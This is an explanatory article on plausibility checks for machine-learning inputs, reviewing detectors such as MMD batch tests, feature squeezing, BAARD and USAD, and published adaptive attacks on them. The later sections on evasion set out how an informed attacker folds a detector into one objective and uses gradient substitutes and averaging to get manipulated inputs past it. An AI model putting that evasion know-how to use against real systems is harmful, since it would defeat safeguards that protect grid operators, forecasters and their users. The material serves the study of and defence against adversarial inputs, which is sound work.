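# Plausibility checks on AI inputs as protection against manipulation

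## What a plausibility check is and what it has to catch

A plausibility check is an automated test of data before it reaches a machine-learning model (a program that has derived its rules from examples). The check accepts the input, rejects it, or flags it for human review. Typical checks test whether a number is in range, whether the fields of a form agree, or whether a picture looks natural. Engineers introduced them mainly to catch faults, such as a dead sensor or an empty column. Researchers dispute how far they also stop manipulated inputs, meaning data that someone has altered, invented or replayed to change what the model does.

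For example, a power company decides ahead of time which plants to run, using a model that predicts electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and the temperature. If the temperature feed reports 400 °C, a range test rejects the reading. If the reading climbs from 21 to 35 °C within a minute, both values are possible, but a rate-of-change test catches the jump because air does not warm that fast. However, if someone makes the feed report 24 °C on an afternoon when the true temperature is 21 °C, the false reading passes both tests. The model then predicts more air conditioning than people will use, and the company starts a plant it does not need.

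Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tried this in simulation against several neural networks. They chose temperature because operators mostly get it from outside weather services, which are easier to reach than the company's own model. Changing the temperature by a few degrees made the forecasts far too high or far too low, as the attacker chose. In simulations with real demand data, the false forecasts raised operating costs, and they could also lead to load shedding (cutting off some customers to keep the grid running). Outside weather data remains a weak point. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) treats publicly sourced weather data as the attacker's way into plans for restoring power after an outage.

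### Where the check sits

Raw data comes from a sensor, a form or a web page and travels through a network or an outside service. Preprocessing code then converts units, fills gaps, resizes images or splits up text, and the model turns the result into a prediction that a person or another program acts on. An engineer can put a check anywhere between the source and the model, but a range test on the raw data will miss an error that the unit conversion introduces later.

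In business data pipelines, the check usually works on batches. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the system quarantines a new batch and alerts engineers if the batch fails any of a list of constraints. Some practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) let a failed check halt the whole pipeline when bad data could compromise business decisions. A service that has to answer within a second can't wait for an engineer, so it also needs a fallback, perhaps the last good reading or a cruder forecast.

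Some tests called input checks have to run the model they protect. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies an image by reducing the number of colours and smoothing out differences between pixels. It then runs the model on the original and the simplified version, and flags the image if the two predictions differ too much. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, an overview from the Dutch research organisation TNO by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, lists feature squeezing under the "input phase" of a model's life cycle, although it needs two predictions from the model.

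*Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents SaneDL, a tool that checks inputs inside the protected model. It places autoencoders (small networks that compress data and rebuild it) between the model's layers. They rebuild the intermediate values of familiar inputs well and those of unfamiliar ones badly. An input fails if any rebuilding error exceeds a threshold, and thresholds of two to four times the average error on the training data work well.

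Only tests that look at the input alone are strictly upstream of the model. They take little compute, work for any model that takes the same data, and stop a bad input before it reaches a vulnerable component. A test that runs the model can also use the model's response as evidence, but by then the input has reached the component the attacker was targeting.

### Five kinds of check

Format and range tests compare single values with fixed expectations. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (2026) lists checks for missing values and value ranges as typical rules in Deequ, Amazon's library for testing data, and *A survey of open-source data quality tools* (2024) adds limits on text length and the number of digits. Anyone can write such rules without knowing the model, and an attacker needs to know very little to satisfy them.

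Other rules check that the fields of one record are consistent with each other. For example, the dew point cannot exceed the air temperature, and a hospital discharge cannot precede the admission. In the fictitious booking system that *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) uses as its running example, every booking with the status "COMPLETED" must have an email address, because a later program sends mail to it. Such rules make forgery more laborious, but someone who controls the whole record can fill it in consistently.

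A check can also compare the input with independent measurements, such as those from a neighbouring weather station or a second sensor. Weather services do this on a global scale through data assimilation, which merges observations from satellites, balloons, ships and land stations into one estimate of the atmosphere. The assimilation software searches for an atmospheric state that fits both the observations and a short-term forecast computed from earlier states (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*). A station that reports 20 °C when the other observations and the forecast indicate 0 °C is easy to spot.

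A check for statistical similarity to past data compares distributions, so it can detect problems that no single value reveals. Engineers compare averages, quantiles or the share of missing entries with those of earlier data. For example, a thermometer that is stuck at 24 °C and reports every minute passes a range test about ten thousand times a week, but its zero variance shows that it is faulty. An input that looks very different from the model's training data is called out-of-distribution, whether or not anyone manipulated it.

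Finally, learned detectors are themselves trained models. Engineers train some of them only on normal inputs, to score how unusual a new input is, and others on both clean and manipulated examples, to tell the two apart.

### Three kinds of manipulation

Impossible values, such as 400 °C, a negative age, or text where a number belongs, are the crudest kind of input a plausibility check has to catch. Someone might send them to crash a model or force an extreme output. A range test works almost perfectly against them if an engineer has set the right limits.

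Small perturbations are harder. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model misclassifies it. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, writing from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, count such inputs among the weaknesses that differ in quality from those of classical software. The same technique works on models that output numbers. To say how small "slightly" is, an analysis fixes a perturbation limit, ε, the largest change that it allows the attacker. In the demand-forecasting study the attacker solves

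$$\min_{\tilde X}\ \gamma f_\theta(\tilde X)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde X - X\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $X$ stands for the original temperatures, $\tilde X$ for the false ones and $f_\theta$ for the forecasting model, with its other inputs left out for brevity. Setting γ to 1 lowers the forecast, and setting it to −1 raises it. The subscript $p$ selects the distance: with $p = 0$ the limit applies to the number of altered readings, with $p = \infty$ to the largest single alteration. So an ε of three degrees under $p = \infty$ lets the attacker move every reading by up to three degrees.

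The limit ε stands in for the plausibility check, on the assumption that any input closer than ε to the original will pass. The defender is in a worse position than the formula suggests, because she receives only $\tilde X$ and cannot measure its distance from an original she does not have.

For weather data, Imgrund and colleagues define ε as the maximum standard deviation of the added noise, which must average zero and stay below the natural variance of each quantity. Within that limit, they altered less than 0.1% of the measurements, a smaller share than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies, and made Google's forecasting model GenCast predict heat waves and hurricanes that were not coming. They also shifted the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under theoretically ideal conditions for the defender, detection success stayed below 3.1%. They assume a strong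 attacker who has full knowledge of the model and can change the assimilated data directly. A saboteur at one satellite would find the attack harder.

Another kind of data is plausible but false. Examples include an invented invoice with correct totals, a photograph of somebody else's dented car, and yesterday's readings sent again today. The 24 °C reading is also an example if the person who entered it did no calculation and just wanted a higher number. Such data can be far from the truth and still contain nothing odd, because the same record would be acceptable if it were true. No check that examines only the record can distinguish a false record from an identical true one. That requires evidence from another source.

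### What "reliable" means

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Neither means much alone. The PrismaDV paper includes a trial with 63 pairs of tables, one good and one faulty in each pair, and one statistical novelty test rejected all 63 faulty tables. It also rejected all 63 good ones. (How many alarms turn out to be real depends further on the base rate, the share of all incoming inputs that are manipulated.)

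Both numbers also depend on who produced the bad inputs. SaneDL flagged 99.2% of handwritten digits that its developers had mixed in among pictures of clothing, with false alarms on 1.6% of the clothing. When they mixed company logos in among traffic signs, it flagged 92.7% of the logos on one of the two networks they tested, with false alarms on 8.0% of the signs. These are good results, but the inputs were merely in the wrong place, and nobody had designed the digits to get past SaneDL.

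An oblivious attacker does not know that a check is in place. A partly informed attacker knows that the check exists, and perhaps what kind it is, but not its thresholds or internal parameters. A fully informed attacker knows everything about the check and the model and can test inputs on copies of both. An adaptive attacker is anyone who knows of the check and designs the input to pass it as well as fool the model.

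In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) set out a similar scale of perfect, limited and zero knowledge of the machine-learning system. Even an attacker with "zero" knowledge knows that a car's sign recogniser works on pictures of road signs. An attacker who knows little about the model can also adapt to the check. In the main scenario that Chen and colleagues studied for demand forecasts, the attacker knows none of the forecasting model's parameters, but keeps the false temperatures close to the originals because operators run bad-data detection.

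When a check is meant to catch faults, "reliable" has its everyday statistical meaning. How a thermometer breaks does not depend on the test, so a test that caught 95% of stuck sensors last year will probably catch about the same share next year. Past rates are also a guide for careless fraud, because a person who pads an insurance claim has usually not studied the check, but these rates drift as people find out what gets through.

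Average performance is the wrong measure of a check against a determined attacker, who needs only one input that passes. Even if a check stops 99% of blind, independent attempts, a hundred attempts give him a 63% chance of at least one success, and a determined attacker does not try blindly. The check should instead be judged by whether an input exists that both passes it and does the damage, and by how hard that input is to find. Berghoff and colleagues warned in 2020 that adaptive attackers might get round any single AI-specific defence published up to then, and recommended combining measures at several levels.

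### What checks do well

The best argument for plausibility checks is their record of catching faults. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, the Google paper behind the tool TensorFlow Data Validation, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) observe that errors in the input can cancel any gain in a model's speed or accuracy. They want engineers to treat training and live data as a production asset. This has become ordinary practice. Besides Google's tool, companies use Deequ and Great Expectations, and the large cloud providers sell comparable services.

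TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ can suggest rules by profiling a sample of good data, and engineers then edit those rules. A rule might require that one column be at least 99% filled wherever the value in another column exceeds ten. Such rules use totals and approximate statistics that a computer can calculate quickly, so they remain practical for tables with billions of rows.

PrismaDV, a recent successor, uses a language model to analyse the code of the program that will consume the data, infer what that program assumes about the data, and write rules to match. Its developers injected errors into 25 batches from each of five datasets and paired the batches with 60 such programs, giving 1,500 pairs of program and batch. The errors crashed the program or broke one of its assumptions in 673 pairs and did no harm in the other 827.

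| Tool | Harmful batches rejected (of 673) | Harmless batches rejected (of 827) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ, automatic rules | 560 (83%) | 693 (84%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 456 (68%) | 475 (57%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 368 (55%) | 112 (14%) |

Every one of these batches contained errors, and Deequ, which is built to detect errors, flagged about five in six, with no visible difference between errors that mattered and errors that didn't. PrismaDV made only a sixth as many needless rejections as Deequ, but it let through 305 harmful batches. The errors were artificial, a language model drafted the programs, and Deequ would do better with the hand-editing that engineers normally add, but the trade-off is familiar in practice. When there are too many false alarms, people stop reading them. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*,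 therefore worked on precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem. In a case study at a large technology company, their method was on average 2.1 times as precise as an earlier one.

Checks against faults also improve with use, because the faults they miss tend to cause visible failures. In the booking example, a batch with a missing email address passes, a program crashes overnight, and the engineers add a rule the next day. Chen and colleagues point out that a passed check tells little by itself, since the data may be clean or may contain an error that the rule does not cover. The engineers learn which it was from the crash. A person who wants tomorrow's demand forecast to be five per cent too high will take care not to cause a crash, so the engineers may not learn that a rule is missing.

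### Four views

Some people think plausibility checks can catch manipulated inputs because any manipulation leaves traces that natural data lacks. Critics reply that an attacker who knows the check can treat it as one more condition to satisfy and will usually find an input that satisfies it. Others think a check works if and only if it uses evidence the attacker cannot influence. Some would rather secure the system around the model by limiting what a wrong output can trigger and by authenticating the data. Authentication proves, usually cryptographically, where data came from and that nobody has changed it since.

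## The case that manipulated inputs leave detectable traces

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are grids of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. Almost all possible images on such a grid look like static, and only a tiny share look like handwriting. People who think manipulation is detectable start from this fact. An attacker chooses pixel values for their effect on a model, not to resemble pen strokes, so the altered image will probably have some property that handwriting lacks. The same should hold for other data. If someone shifts each hour's temperature by up to three degrees, in whichever direction raises a demand forecast most, the altered series may zigzag in a way that air temperature does not.

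If this is right, a defender with plenty of clean data and a way to measure departures from it can detect an attack she has never seen, because it will stand out for the same reason as a known one. Failed attempts will stand out too. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out that a persistent attacker will occasionally succeed even against a strong defence, but that an online service that notices the failed attempts can identify the client and block it. This partly answers the objection that an attacker needs only one input that passes, since he may have to send many others first unless he can practise on his own copy of the model.

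Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers still base new detectors on methods from 2017 to 2023.

### Testing a batch against clean data

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied such a test to adversarial examples. They measured the difference between two batches by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

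$$\mathrm{MMD}(X_1,X_2)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{1i})-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x_{2i})\right)$$

Here $X_1$ is a batch of $n$ clean inputs and $X_2$ a batch of $m$ incoming ones. A function $f$ turns each input into a single number, and the bracket holds the difference between the two batch averages. "Sup" means that we use whichever function in the set $\mathcal F$ makes this difference largest. If both batches come from the same source, no function in the set will separate their averages by much. We have to limit the set to fairly smooth functions, because otherwise it would always contain one that separates any two batches. A computer can calculate the result from how similar the inputs are to each other within each batch and across the two, without trying the functions one by one.

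Even two clean batches differ a little by chance, so Grosse and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times to estimate how large such differences get. They flagged a batch if a difference as large as the one they observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. About 95% of clean batches passed, as expected with that threshold.

The test needed more altered inputs to detect some attacks than others. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the model's error. With 50 such images from MNIST, the test flagged the batch in all 200 trials. It needed 100 images for a saliency-map attack, which changes only a few influential pixels, and 10 for an attack on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Even with batches of 500, the test did not detect an attack on decision trees that altered about one pixel per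 image.

On a set of Android malware and a set of medical records, batches of 10 to 50 inputs were enough to detect manipulation. On the malware data, though, the gradient-sign and support-vector attacks were too easy to detect, because they put fractions into fields that can hold only 0 or 1, which an ordinary format test would have caught.

This test runs on the raw inputs before they reach the model, so it works with any model. But it cannot judge a single input, because one image gives almost no information about the distribution it came from. Grosse and colleagues also tried simple outlier tests on single inputs, but many of these failed on such high-dimensional data. An operator can therefore learn that somebody is attacking, but not which inputs to reject. The test also detects attacks less reliably when the attacker hides a few altered inputs among many unaltered ones.

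The MMD measures how much two sets of inputs differ, whatever the cause. It averaged 0.105 between ordinary training and test digits. A weak gradient-sign attack raised it to 0.281, but mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, so a scanner that flipped its images would look like an attack.

### Training a detector on known attacks

Researchers turned to learned detectors to judge inputs one at a time. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes how to train one. Engineers first train the classifier as usual, then attack it with a known method to make an altered copy of each training image. This doubles the size of the set, with originals labelled 0 and altered copies labelled 1. Next they freeze the classifier, so that its accuracy cannot suffer, and train a small second network to estimate the probability $p$ that an image has been altered. The training penalty is $-\log p$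 for an altered image and $-\log(1-p)$ for an original, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

The second network branches off from one of the classifier's layers and reads the values there, so the classifier has to process the input first. Engineers could use the same method to train a separate network on raw pixels, which would check inputs before they reach the classifier.

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier. They attacked a trained model, then trained a new one with an extra output class for the altered images, which made up a third of each training batch. On MNIST, the new model assigned to the extra class more than 99.7% of images altered by the gradient-sign attack and 84% of those altered by the saliency-map attack. It also wrongly assigned about 0.5% of clean digits to that class, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between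 98.0% and 98.8%.

The method hardly worked on the malware data. The gradient-sign attack still succeeded 92% of the time, and the extra class only raised the average number of features the attacker had to change in the saliency-map attack from 2.3 to 5.8.

Such a detector can sometimes recognise attacks it was not trained on. A model that Grosse and colleagues trained only on the saliency-map attack caught 97% of gradient-sign images of the usual strength, but one trained only on gradient-sign images caught fewer than 10% of the saliency-map ones. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) reported that a detector trained on strong attacks did well on weak ones. That detector uses saliency, a measure of how much each pixel influences the classifier's prediction. Its reported accuracy was 100% on MNIST and above 90% on two sets of photographs, but accuracy combines missed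 attacks and false alarms, so these figures don't give a false alarm rate.

So the defender should train her detector on the subtlest attack she knows, and can then expect it to catch cruder attacks of the same kind. This is useful, but it still requires some knowledge of the attack. Xu and colleagues objected at the time that learned detectors need many attacked examples and tend to overfit to the methods that produced them.

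### Comparing predictions before and after simplification

Feature squeezing detects manipulated images without needing examples of attacks. It works because images contain far more detail than a classifier needs. One squeezer rounds every pixel in an image of a digit to 0 (black) or 1 (white). Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. A dark pixel raised from 0.1 to 0.4 still rounds to 0, and a bright one lowered from 0.9 to 0.6 still rounds to 1. Rounding therefore removes most of the attack, and the classifier labels the rounded copy correctly even though it mislabels the original. The two predictions usually agree for a clean image, so a disagreement suggests manipulation.

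Rounding doesn't help if the attacker turns a few pixels from black to white. Against such attacks Xu and colleagues used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated specks. For colour photographs they added a third squeezer that averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. The score of an image $x$ is then

$$s(x)=\max_k\ \lVert g(x)-g(x_k)\rVert_1$$

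where $g$ gives the model's probabilities for all classes and $x_k$ is the copy made by squeezer $k$. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. A score of 0 means that simplification changed nothing, and a score of 2 means that the model was certain of one class before and of another class after. The operator sets the threshold on clean images alone, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it.

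Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks, with 100 images for each attack and dataset. With a false alarm rate of about 5%, feature squeezing detected 98% of the successful attacks on MNIST. It detected about 85% on both CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, the method caught at least 98% of the images from the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but only 21% of those from the much simpler gradient-sign method. The classifier still mislabelled 62% of the gradient-sign images after the best smoothing, so the score often stayed low. Feature squeezing detects manipulations that stop working when the image is simplified, so a manipulation that survives simplification leaves no trace of this kind, however unnatural the picture may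 be.

A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for most services. If one image in a thousand is manipulated, a check with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 59 false alarms for every manipulated image it catches.

Feature squeezing with three squeezers runs the protected model four times per image, so it is not strictly upstream of the model either. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits the method with detecting several well-known attacks when the attacker is unaware of it. Xu and colleagues largely left attackers who adapt to the method for future work.

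### BAARD and simple input filters

Chemists' models for predicting the properties of molecules are reliable only for compounds similar to those in the training data, so chemists define an "applicability domain" and reject whatever falls outside it. In *BAARD*, Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a three-stage detector for manipulated inputs.

The applicability stage measures how many standard deviations each input feature lies from its average for the predicted class, and takes the largest deviation as its score. The reliability stage measures the input's distance to the five nearest training examples of the predicted class. A 4 altered so that the model classifies it as a 3 will probably lie far from genuine 3s. The decidability stage finds the hundred nearest training examples of any class and checks whether the model's probability for its prediction is inconsistent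 with the probabilities it gives those neighbours. A simple statistical model, fitted on clean and attacked examples, combines the three scores.

No stage of BAARD can run before the model does. The applicability and reliability stages test only the input, but they need the predicted class to know which training examples to compare it with. The decidability stage also needs the model's full output. For images, Chang and colleagues also replaced the raw pixels with values from inside the network, because scores computed from pixels were too sensitive to noise and to shifts of the picture. Comparing the input with all training data would remove the need for a predicted class, but the check could then no longer detect the mismatch between picture and label that it is built to find.

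Chang and colleagues tested BAARD alongside feature squeezing and other detectors. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. The gradient attacks take many small steps, under a limit on either the largest change to any pixel (L∞) or the overall change (L2). A "small" limit is the lowest at which the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time, and a "large" limit is at least twice that and leaves visible marks.

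| Attack | MNIST: feature squeezing | MNIST: BAARD | CIFAR-10: feature squeezing | CIFAR-10: BAARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L∞, small | 99.3% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 35.4% |
| Gradient, L∞, large | 1.7% | 92.8% | 24.7% | 100.0% |
| Gradient, L2, small | 26.1% | 61.2% | 78.8% | 16.4% |
| Gradient, L2, large | 3.3% | 82.6% | 42.5% | 96.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100.0% | 77.0% | 6.9% | 85.2% |

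Feature squeezing was mostly better at detecting small changes and BAARD at detecting large ones. This fits what they measure, since small changes are fragile and large ones move the input away from genuine examples.

The last row shows that detection rates can differ widely between trials. Feature squeezing caught 7% of the Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 in Chang and colleagues' trial, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 100% for the L2 version of that attack. The trials used different networks, and Xu and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen wrong class while Chang and colleagues accepted any wrong class. Neither trial used attacks designed to get past feature squeezing. Results on tables of numbers were just as uneven. For gradient attacks on a support vector machine, BAARD caught 87% and 100% on banknote measurements, but 22% and 8% on breast cancer records.

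Dasgupta and Gupta (2022), in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, proposed checks that run before the model. They tried about thirty standard image filters, including blurring and edge detection, to expose the noise that an attack adds. Each filter caught between 50% and 75% of the altered digits from each of four attacks. These figures come without false alarm rates, and flagging half of all inputs at random would also catch about 50%. The case for such filters depends on combining them, since blurring worked against the gradient attacks while texture filters worked better against others. Dasgupta and Gupta had a search algorithm assemble short sequences of filters and vary the sequence over time, so that an attacker cannot predict which one he will face.

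They also tested outlier detectors trained only on clean images, which comes closer to a pure test of naturalness. They trained each detector on a thousand genuine zeros and tested it on 500 more and 500 altered by the gradient-sign method. The best detectors were right 99% of the time. An autoencoder, the kind of network that SaneDL uses, was right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In their design, these detectors run after the model because the predicted class determines which detector to use.

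### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors, like earlier ones, check either single inputs or batches. Perturbation forgery, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, checks each input separately. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) group it with earlier methods that add random noise to an input and measure how unstable the prediction becomes. They note that single-input detectors have no explicit guarantee on false alarms.

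USAD, published in June 2026, is a batch test in the tradition of Grosse and colleagues. By then researchers had improved the MMD test by applying it to features, the values in one of the classifier's last layers, instead of raw pixels. A 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML also used the MMD on internal features. Zhou and colleagues found that such tests still lose power quickly as batches shrink. The MMD responds mainly to shifts in averages, and adversarial examples often differ more in how widely their features are spread. USAD therefore measures spread directly:

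$$V = 1-\text{average similarity between two different inputs in the batch}$$

The similarity is close to 1 for inputs with nearly identical features and close to 0 for inputs with very different features, so $V$ is small for a tight cluster and large for a scattered one. The first part of the test is the squared difference between $V$ for a clean reference set and $V$ for the incoming batch. For the second part, the software adds a little random noise to each input several times and records how the input's features vary. Adversarial examples tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where small disturbances have larger effects.

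USAD combines both parts into one number. To set the threshold, it shuffles the clean and incoming inputs together many times and recalculates the number for each random split. This guarantees that at most 5% of clean batches raise an alarm, provided the clean reference set represents honest traffic.

USAD flagged nearly every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images when each image was altered by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps. The best competing test flagged 75% of batches, and a standard MMD test on features flagged 29%. At least for batches, these results contradict the 2017 view of Xu and colleagues that sample statistics were unlikely to separate such subtle changes from clean data.

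Mixing a larger share of clean images into the batch weakens the test, as it did in 2017. USAD flagged 90% of 50-image batches with 20 adversarial images, but only 35% of those with 10. The measure of spread on its own flagged 78% of the batches with 10. An attacker who needs only one wrong prediction can hide one altered image among hundreds of ordinary ones, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such a batch can be effectively indistinguishable from a clean one.

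USAD reads the classifier's features, so, like feature squeezing, it is not strictly upstream. A harmless change in the data, such as a new camera, can also trigger an alarm if it alters the spread or stability of those features. Zhou and colleagues recommend using the test as a monitor. After an alarm, the operator can slow down the sender, alert a person, or run a detector that checks each input in the suspicious batch. USAD can also rank the inputs in a batch by how much they contributed to the alarm, but its guarantee covers only the batch as a whole.

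### Whether an attack has to leave a trace

These experiments show that checks can catch known attacks when the attacker is unaware of the check, often at high rates if the detector suits the attack. This is useful because many people who attack a service will use a published tool and never learn that a check exists. Any broader claim assumes that no attacker can remove the trace and still fool the model.

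Grosse and colleagues argued for this assumption using examples such as handwritten 4s. A model learns only an approximation of what 4s look like. An altered 4 is still a 4, so it belongs to the true range of 4s. If altered 4s also followed the distribution the model has learned, the model would classify them correctly. Since it misclassifies them, they must follow a different distribution, and a statistical test can detect any difference between distributions if it has enough examples.

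But the same reasoning applies to a clumsy 4 that an honest person wrote and the model misread. The argument shows that inputs the model misreads differ from what it has learned, not that anyone tampered with them. Grosse and colleagues also concede that "enough examples" could mean infinitely many. The one-pixel attack on decision trees had an MMD of 0.100, slightly below the 0.105 for ordinary test digits. The argument also does not show that the attack needs any particular property, such as fragility or an unusual spread. Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their abstract saying that attacks based on optimisation had since defeated their method, though they required more computation.

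A better argument is that both small and large changes create problems for the attacker. A small change leaves the input close to the boundary between classes, where noise or smoothing can reverse the prediction. A larger change makes the prediction stable but moves the input away from genuine examples. Chang and colleagues saw this in their trials on CIFAR-10. As the changes grew, the classifier became more confident in its wrong predictions, so the decidability stage failed while the applicability score rose.

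The dilemma protects a model only if every manipulated input fails at least one of the two kinds of check. In the same trials, feature squeezing caught 26% of the MNIST images with small L2 changes, and BAARD caught 61%. Even if the two never caught the same image, at least 12% got past both, although no one was trying to evade both checks.

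## The case that an informed attacker can evade such checks

A model that reads handwritten digits has ten possible answers. Adding a plausibility check creates a larger classifier with an eleventh answer, "reject". An attacker who knows about the check can attack this larger classifier directly. He might look for a slightly altered 4 that it accepts and labels "9", when either "4" or "reject" would have been safe. Small changes fool most classifiers, and critics of plausibility checks see no reason why adding a "reject" answer would change that.

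Critics attribute the high detection rates in trials with oblivious attackers to the fact that those attacks searched only for inputs that fool the model. The inputs they found happened to share some property that the checks could detect, such as a fragile prediction. An attacker who searches for inputs that fool the model and lack this property will find different ones.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who attacks after the defender has completely specified the defence and is restricted only by agreed limits, such as how much the input may be perturbed. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can attack again.

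### One objective for the model and the check

Let $m(\tilde x)$ be a number that is zero or less when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and let $d(\tilde x)$ be zero or less when the check accepts the input. The attacker then looks for an input that minimises

$$J(\tilde x)=\max(m(\tilde x),0)+\lambda\,\max(d(\tilde x),0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

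where λ is a positive number that sets how much weight the check gets. $J$ is zero exactly when the input both fools the model and passes the check. The attacker starts from the original picture and calculates how $J$ would respond to a small change in each pixel. He then moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers $J$, and repeats this many times. This is how attacks on an undefended model work too, except that the check has added a second term.

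Hand-written rules are even easier for an attacker to include in the search. If the power company rejects any series in which the temperature changes by more than three degrees between readings, the attacker adds that limit as another constraint and runs the same search.

Some checks make it harder for an attacker to search for an input that passes. Rounding pixels to black or white leaves no useful gradient to follow, and a check that adds random noise gives a different answer each time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard ways around both problems. The attacker runs the real rounding step forwards but uses a smooth substitute to calculate gradients, and he handles the noise by averaging gradients over many random draws.

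The attacker's search can still fail, either because every input that fools the model also fails the check or because the attacker chose a poor objective. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether attackers can evade checks in practice.

### Ten detectors from 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried attackers who were unaware of the detector, partly informed about it or fully informed about it. For every image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the model choose a particular wrong class. The larger this change has to be, the more the detector hinders the attacker.

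Two of the detectors are trained on attacked examples. One is the extra-class model of Grosse and colleagues, and the other is a separate network that takes the pixels as input. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered digits, respectively, when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the model into one function:

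$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{for each ordinary class } i\\[2pt] (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & \text{for "reject"}\end{cases}$$

Here $Z(x)_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, and the class with the highest score is the output. $D(x)$ is positive when the detector flags the input and negative when it accepts it. Suppose the highest digit score is 12, for "9". If $D$ is 0.5, "reject" scores 18 and the input is rejected. If $D$ is −0.5, "reject" scores only 6 and the output is "9". Carlini and Wagner ran their existing attack program on $G$ as if it were an ordinary network with eleven classes.

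The attack succeeded every time against both detectors. The average change to a digit, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was 2.05 without a detector, 2.26 (10% more) against the extra-class model and 2.31 (13% more) against the separate network. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, a change of 2.26 would alter each pixel by about 8% of the range from black to white, compared with 7% for a change of 2.05.

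Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could evade this detector without knowing its parameters. They split the training data in half, trained a model with an extra class for adversarial inputs on each half, and designed the attack on the first model. The attack succeeded against the second model 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than the same procedure needed against an undefended model.

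Even against an oblivious attacker, these two detectors had to reject 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs to catch 70% of the altered ones.

The table shows how three other methods performed. The last column gives the change an attacker needed to get past both the model and the detector.

| Method | Oblivious attack | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading the model's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
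| Blurring the image first, MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Random switching-off of model parts, MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random switching-off of model parts, CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Blurring added no protection against an informed attacker, because the attack can treat the blurring step as one more layer at the front of the network. The detector that was hardest to evade runs the model about 30 times, randomly switching off different parts each time, and flags the input if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first objective failed against it, since the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then looked for images that many versions of the model with parts randomly switched off would all mislabel, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the photographs were five times as large as without the detector, but still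 invisible.

One of the traces came from the dataset. An earlier study had found that adversarial digits differed from natural ones in certain rarely used combinations of pixels. Carlini and Wagner attributed this difference to the image border, which ordinary attacks lighten slightly. In MNIST, the border is almost always black because the digits are centered. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker on MNIST can avoid it by leaving the border unchanged.

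The MMD batch test of Grosse and colleagues failed even against an attack that was not adapted to it. It did not distinguish 100 digits altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack from clean digits, or 10,000 altered photographs from clean ones. Of the ten detectors, five gave no extra protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

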